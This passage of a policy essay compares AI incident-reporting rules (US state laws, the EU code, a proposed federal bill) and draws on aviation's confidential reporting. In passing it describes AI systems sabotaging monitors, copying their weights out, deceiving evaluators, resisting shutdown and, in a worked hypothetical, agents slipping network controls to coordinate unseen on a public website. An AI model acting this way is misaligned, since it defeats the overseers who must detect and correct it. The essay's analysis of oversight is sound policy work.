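All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The yearly summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. With only a few labs reporting, officials may be unable to describe an incident without identifying the company, so the summaries could contain little more than the number of incidents.

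Public reports about incidents will also come late. If a lab reports an incident in Illinois in January 2027, the state doesn't have to publish anything about it until January 2029.

Labs must publish some documents themselves. When a large lab releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, either in a system card or elsewhere. California lets the lab remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The lab must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

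The act doesn't require an official to approve these redactions, so a lab could remove a passage about deception and cite national security. A promise of confidentiality to the government isn't a law, so a lab that had made one would still have to argue that publication would harm national security or cite one of the act's other grounds. But having to give a reason is useful, because outsiders who see that a lab has removed something for national security can ask officials whether they agree.

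Labs also can't use redactions to mislead people. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. A lab could leave out a test in which its model sabotaged its monitors, but it would be risky to claim in the same document that monitoring had found nothing alarming.

The states' definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which matters particularly for models that governments treat as strategic assets. If a model on a military network deceived its operators, a lab could argue that any resulting danger came from lawful military activity and that it had nothing to report to California. That argument would be harder to make if the model behaved the same way at a bank.

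### The European code

The EU code is a voluntary way for labs to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
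- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental rights

The first report must describe what happened, the model's involvement and the lab's response. Later reports must analyse the root cause, including what the model wrote and which safeguards failed. These requirements go far beyond the "short and plain statement" that the American states require. The Hugging Face attack would very probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the code would have required a report, whereas California might not have required one.

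The code defines a near miss as a case where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, but labs only have to report those that seem connected to an actual serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives labs some leeway.

European officials may learn more about misalignment through another route, because a lab must assess the risks of its most advanced models and report its measures to the AI Office before putting them on the market. The lab should consider risks including misalignment with human intent and collusion between models. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

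The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Federal pre-emption and the AI Incident Reporting Act

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, all three state systems. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state AI regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. No federal law overriding the state acts appears to have passed by early December 2026.

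The state laws also let labs comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if officials approve it. California could approve a federal rule that doesn't require labs to report to the state. New York would still get copies of incident reports. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also matched its rules on risk assessment and audits, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. So even without pre-emption, California could end up relying on reports that went only to the federal government.

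Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create a federal incident reporting system on 25 June 2026, while the export controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would cover much more misalignment than the state laws do. The commerce secretary would decide which models it covers, separately from the NSA's decisions under Executive Order 14409. A lab would have seven days to report signs that a covered model was trying to:

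- evade human oversight
- deceive evaluators or operators
- get round safeguards
- resist shutdown or modification
- gain unauthorised access to tools, systems or privileges

The bill covers behaviour even if it causes no harm. It also covers near misses that only luck or someone else's actions kept from seriously endangering national security or the public. It excludes behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it, if the model isn't in use and the result doesn't indicate how the model would behave in use.

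The reports would be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. The commerce secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. That would make it harder for one department to hide a finding, but the bill doesn't provide for even a yearly public count of the reports.

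The federal bill's penalties could also change a lab's decision. Suppose a lab expects to lose $20 million in business if it reports an incident, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that officials will discover an unreported one. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty for staying silent is at most $300,000. The federal bill allows $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Sixty days of silence could cost $120 million, for an expected penalty of $36 million, so the lab would do better to report.

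State penalties might still be enough in ordinary cases, because a lab shouldn't lose many customers over a confidential report. But they would not be enough if the lab feared that officials would respond by taking its best model offline.

Two other federal bills deal with transparency. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed audits and transparency reports for large labs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists a Senate bill, introduced on 21 July, to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

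### A harmless escape under each rule

Suppose a lab is training agents that should have no access to the open internet. The agents find a gap in the network controls and spend three weeks leaving one another notes on a hobby website that anyone can edit. The site keeps working and nobody loses money. The lab discovers the notes in its own logs, and they are clearly a misalignment finding, like the German wiki incident.

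| Rule | Must the lab report it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Probably not | Whether the agents deceived the lab to get round its controls, and whether this demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe |
| EU code | Probably not | Whether posting the notes was a serious cybersecurity breach or did serious harm |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably yes, if it became law and covered the model | Whether the agents were trying to get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access |

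Under the three states' laws, the agents' use of a gap in the network might not count as deception. If the agents had disguised their messages as software downloads to fool the lab's monitors, they would have met the first half of the deception clause, but the lab would still have to decide whether notes on a hobby website demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

The lab could reasonably decide either way about whether it has to report the case. Agents that coordinate unseen for three weeks have shown that they can evade the lab's control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe in the law. But they may only have been trying to pass a test, with no means of hurting anyone. A lab that wanted to stay quiet could choose the second interpretation in good faith, and officials would never hear about the case.

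The European rules don't fit well either. The Next Web concluded that the wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, and that OpenAI had a point when it said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The case would look more like a breach if the agents had used a stolen password to post their notes.

None of these rules would require the lab to tell the website's owner, other labs or the public. The deadlines also start only when the lab knows about an incident or has the facts to recognise one, so they would have done little about the three months in which evidence of Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed in its files.

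### What aviation gains from confidentiality

Confidential reporting has two advantages. A lab can give officials attack code, network details and full transcripts that would be dangerous to publish. It may also be franker, because it doesn't have to worry about how customers and competitors will react. Aviation provides the best evidence that confidentiality encourages frankness.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

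The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had reason to be wary of it, because the FAA also punishes them for breaking rules. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
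2. Experienced analysts read it and may call the person for more details.
3. NASA removes the names and other identifying details.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and adds anonymised reports to a public database.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the FAA can still find that a violation occurred. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA has received about two million reports.

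Denmark provides a clearer test of whether such protection increases candour. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers and other aviation workers to report certain incidents, but promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. The country's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked there. Incidents can't have become 65 times as common in a year, so most of these reports must have described incidents that people would not have reported before.

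It's harder to tell how many crashes this kind of reporting prevents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved since the 1970s. The number of voluntary reports also doesn't show how often a problem occurs. But the Danish figures are strong evidence that fear of punishment can keep people from reporting most of what they know about their industry's mistakes.

Aviation reporting protects the identity of the person who reports, but the public can read what happened. That confidentiality is worthwhile because others can learn from the reports. The AI laws keep both the lab's identity and the details of the incident from the public, so they don't allow the same shared learning.

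AI labs can't copy aviation's incident reporting exactly. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually protects them. With only a few frontier labs, readers could often guess which one an anonymous report described. Anonymity is still sometimes possible, as METR's catalogue includes incidents from two unnamed companies. For the most distinctive incidents, labs would need legal protection instead.

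### What goes wrong when only officials know

If officials don't pass on what they learn, other labs are in the same position as TWA's pilots. The state laws let officials forward reports to other parts of government, and the federal bill lets the Commerce Department share them with other agencies. Neither the state laws nor the bill sets up a routine for warning other labs. An official could still contact a competitor, but would have to weigh the first lab's trade secrets in deciding what to say. Independent researchers also can't check whether a lab's fix works or only hides the problem.

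Officials may also lack the staff to do this work themselves. Congress gave the American testing institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. Its British counterpart had about £66 million a year in 2025, roughly eight times as much. Both figures predate the incidents of 2026, and the American one excludes the NSA's classified testing. Still, the United States appears to have spent much less than Britain on civilian testing, even though it has most of the leading labs.

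Europe has had similar problems. When the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter finished their work in July 2025, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote that the office had excellent staff, but so few that nobody had the job of following frontier AI development.

If ten labs each reported one serious incident a month, and checking each one took two specialists two weeks, the checks would require 40 weeks of work every month, or about ten people working full time. The AI Incident Reporting Act could produce far more reports than that, because models often try to deceive their evaluators. Officials would need to let labs group similar cases, or they could miss serious cases among the trivial ones.

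California's reports go to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York has a partial solution, because its new office can charge large labs for its running costs, which gives it steadier funding. But an office that depends on fees from a few companies may hesitate to antagonize them.

A government that uses or partly owns a model may also have its own reasons to keep misalignment secret. The Pentagon wouldn't want an enemy to know that a model in its planning software sometimes ignores orders. The official who bought the model might worry about being blamed, and a government with shares in the lab could lose money if the problem became public. The B-29 crash and the plutonium experiments show that officials can confuse such motives with national security.

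A government that depends on a model also has a strong reason to want it fixed. A defence ministry that learns of a fault will probably press the lab harder than an ordinary customer could. But the ministry might be satisfied once its own copy is safe, even if hospitals and banks are still using the faulty version.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, published the essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Kokotajlo feared that a company would build AGI and use it internally for months while only its staff, and perhaps a few officials, knew what it could do.

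Kokotajlo thought this secrecy would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI. A small group of people under intense pressure, who would tend to share the same assumptions, would decide whether it was aligned. Most of the world's experts couldn't examine the evidence or suggest a fix. Secrecy would also concentrate power, because whoever controlled the AI could gain a decisive advantage before the public knew there was anything to object to.

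A defender of secrecy could agree that more experts should see the evidence but deny that the public needs to. The government could give 50 outside researchers security clearances, including some of the lab's harshest critics. They could study attack code, training methods and raw transcripts that no lab could safely publish. They would understand the model better than any reader of a system card, and a rival country would learn nothing that might help it catch up. As Aschenbrenner argued, a comfortable lead would also leave more time to fix the model.

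This proposal is a good answer to the worry about too few experts, but if the officials who want to deploy the model choose the reviewers, they may leave out the critics. Cleared researchers who concluded that the model was dangerous also couldn't warn the public if officials overruled them. The proposal does little about the concentration of power, because the same small group would still control both the AI and the information about it.

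The two positions are easier to reconcile for misalignment findings than for AI development as a whole, because a lab can usually publish a finding without its dangerous details. Experts with security clearances could examine those details while the public learned what the model had done and whether the lab had fixed the problem.

### Publishing the finding before the details

A reporting law could set different deadlines for the finding and its details. Within 15 days, for example, the lab would publish a short notice naming the model and describing the model's behavior. The lab would send the full report to officials, who would remove any dangerous parts and publish the rest after 90 days. If an agency wanted a longer delay, a named official would have to approve it in writing, and the government would publish the number of delays each year.

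A publication deadline would reverse the current default. In the three states, an incident report stays secret unless officials decide to share its contents, so nobody has to justify the secrecy. With a deadline, officials would have to act to keep a report secret, and someone would be responsible for that decision.

Labs might report less if they knew the public would eventually read their reports. A lab could describe an incident vaguely or decide that it didn't have to be reported. Clearer definitions and larger penalties would help. So would making a public notice at least as attractive to the lab as a private report. In Ding's model, a confidential channel increases public warnings only when going public is worth more to the lab than reporting confidentially.

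### Protecting labs that report promptly

The AI Incident Reporting Act already contains strong protection for labs that report to the government. A lab's opponents in court couldn't use its report against it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish it. Officials and victims could still hold the lab responsible for the incident itself if they proved their case with other evidence.

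But the bill's limits on how reports can be used have a large exception. They don't apply when a report is used to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models were officially a response to a national security risk, so the exception would probably allow a report to be used to justify similar controls. The Commerce Department, which would receive the reports, also administered those controls. Labs would therefore have good reason to doubt that the bill would protect them.

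Some exception is necessary, because officials can't ignore a report that a model is about to attack a power grid. Congress could narrow it by limiting it to imminent dangers and requiring written reasons and quick court review. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had a chance to make its case before it lost its product.

The protection also favours private over public disclosure. It covers the report to the government and material the lab creates solely to prepare that report, so plaintiffs could still use a public statement about the same incident against the lab. A cautious lawyer would advise telling the Commerce Department and nobody else. Congress could fix this by extending the same protection to an accurate public notice that the lab publishes by the deadline. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't cover deliberate wrongdoing or an incident the lab first tried to hide.

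### Separating investigators from the agencies that use the models

Outside investigators can check what a lab reports, but not if the lab sets the limits of the investigation, as OpenAI did with METR's. Aviation has a better arrangement for serious accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of both the airlines and the FAA, can demand evidence, and publishes its findings. People suing for damages can't use its accident reports as evidence, so a company risks less by cooperating.

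The American system for testing frontier models has much less separation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI labs.

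This would help catch technical mistakes, and officials could arrange it quickly. The research centres Liu names would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which is one of the labs' most powerful customers. Liu's proposal also keeps the final decision with federal agencies, so it wouldn't guarantee that the public learned what the assessors found.

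A reporting body modelled on NASA's role in aviation would need to be independent of the labs and the agencies that use their models. It shouldn't buy AI, promote AI exports or decide whether a lab can release a model. It would need staff with security clearances, the power to demand records, its own budget and a legal duty to warn other labs. Lab employees should be able to report to it directly, as pilots do to NASA, because executives may not know about an incident or may want to hide it.

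Building such a body would take years and an act of Congress. The state agencies are imperfect substitutes because they have little experience with AI and their laws cover few misalignment findings. But they don't run military models, and the federal government can't simply order them to keep a company's secrets. If Congress replaced the state laws with private reports to the Commerce Department, labs could disclose more misalignment to officials, but the reports would no longer go to the state agencies, the American recipients with the least interest in protecting the models' reputation.
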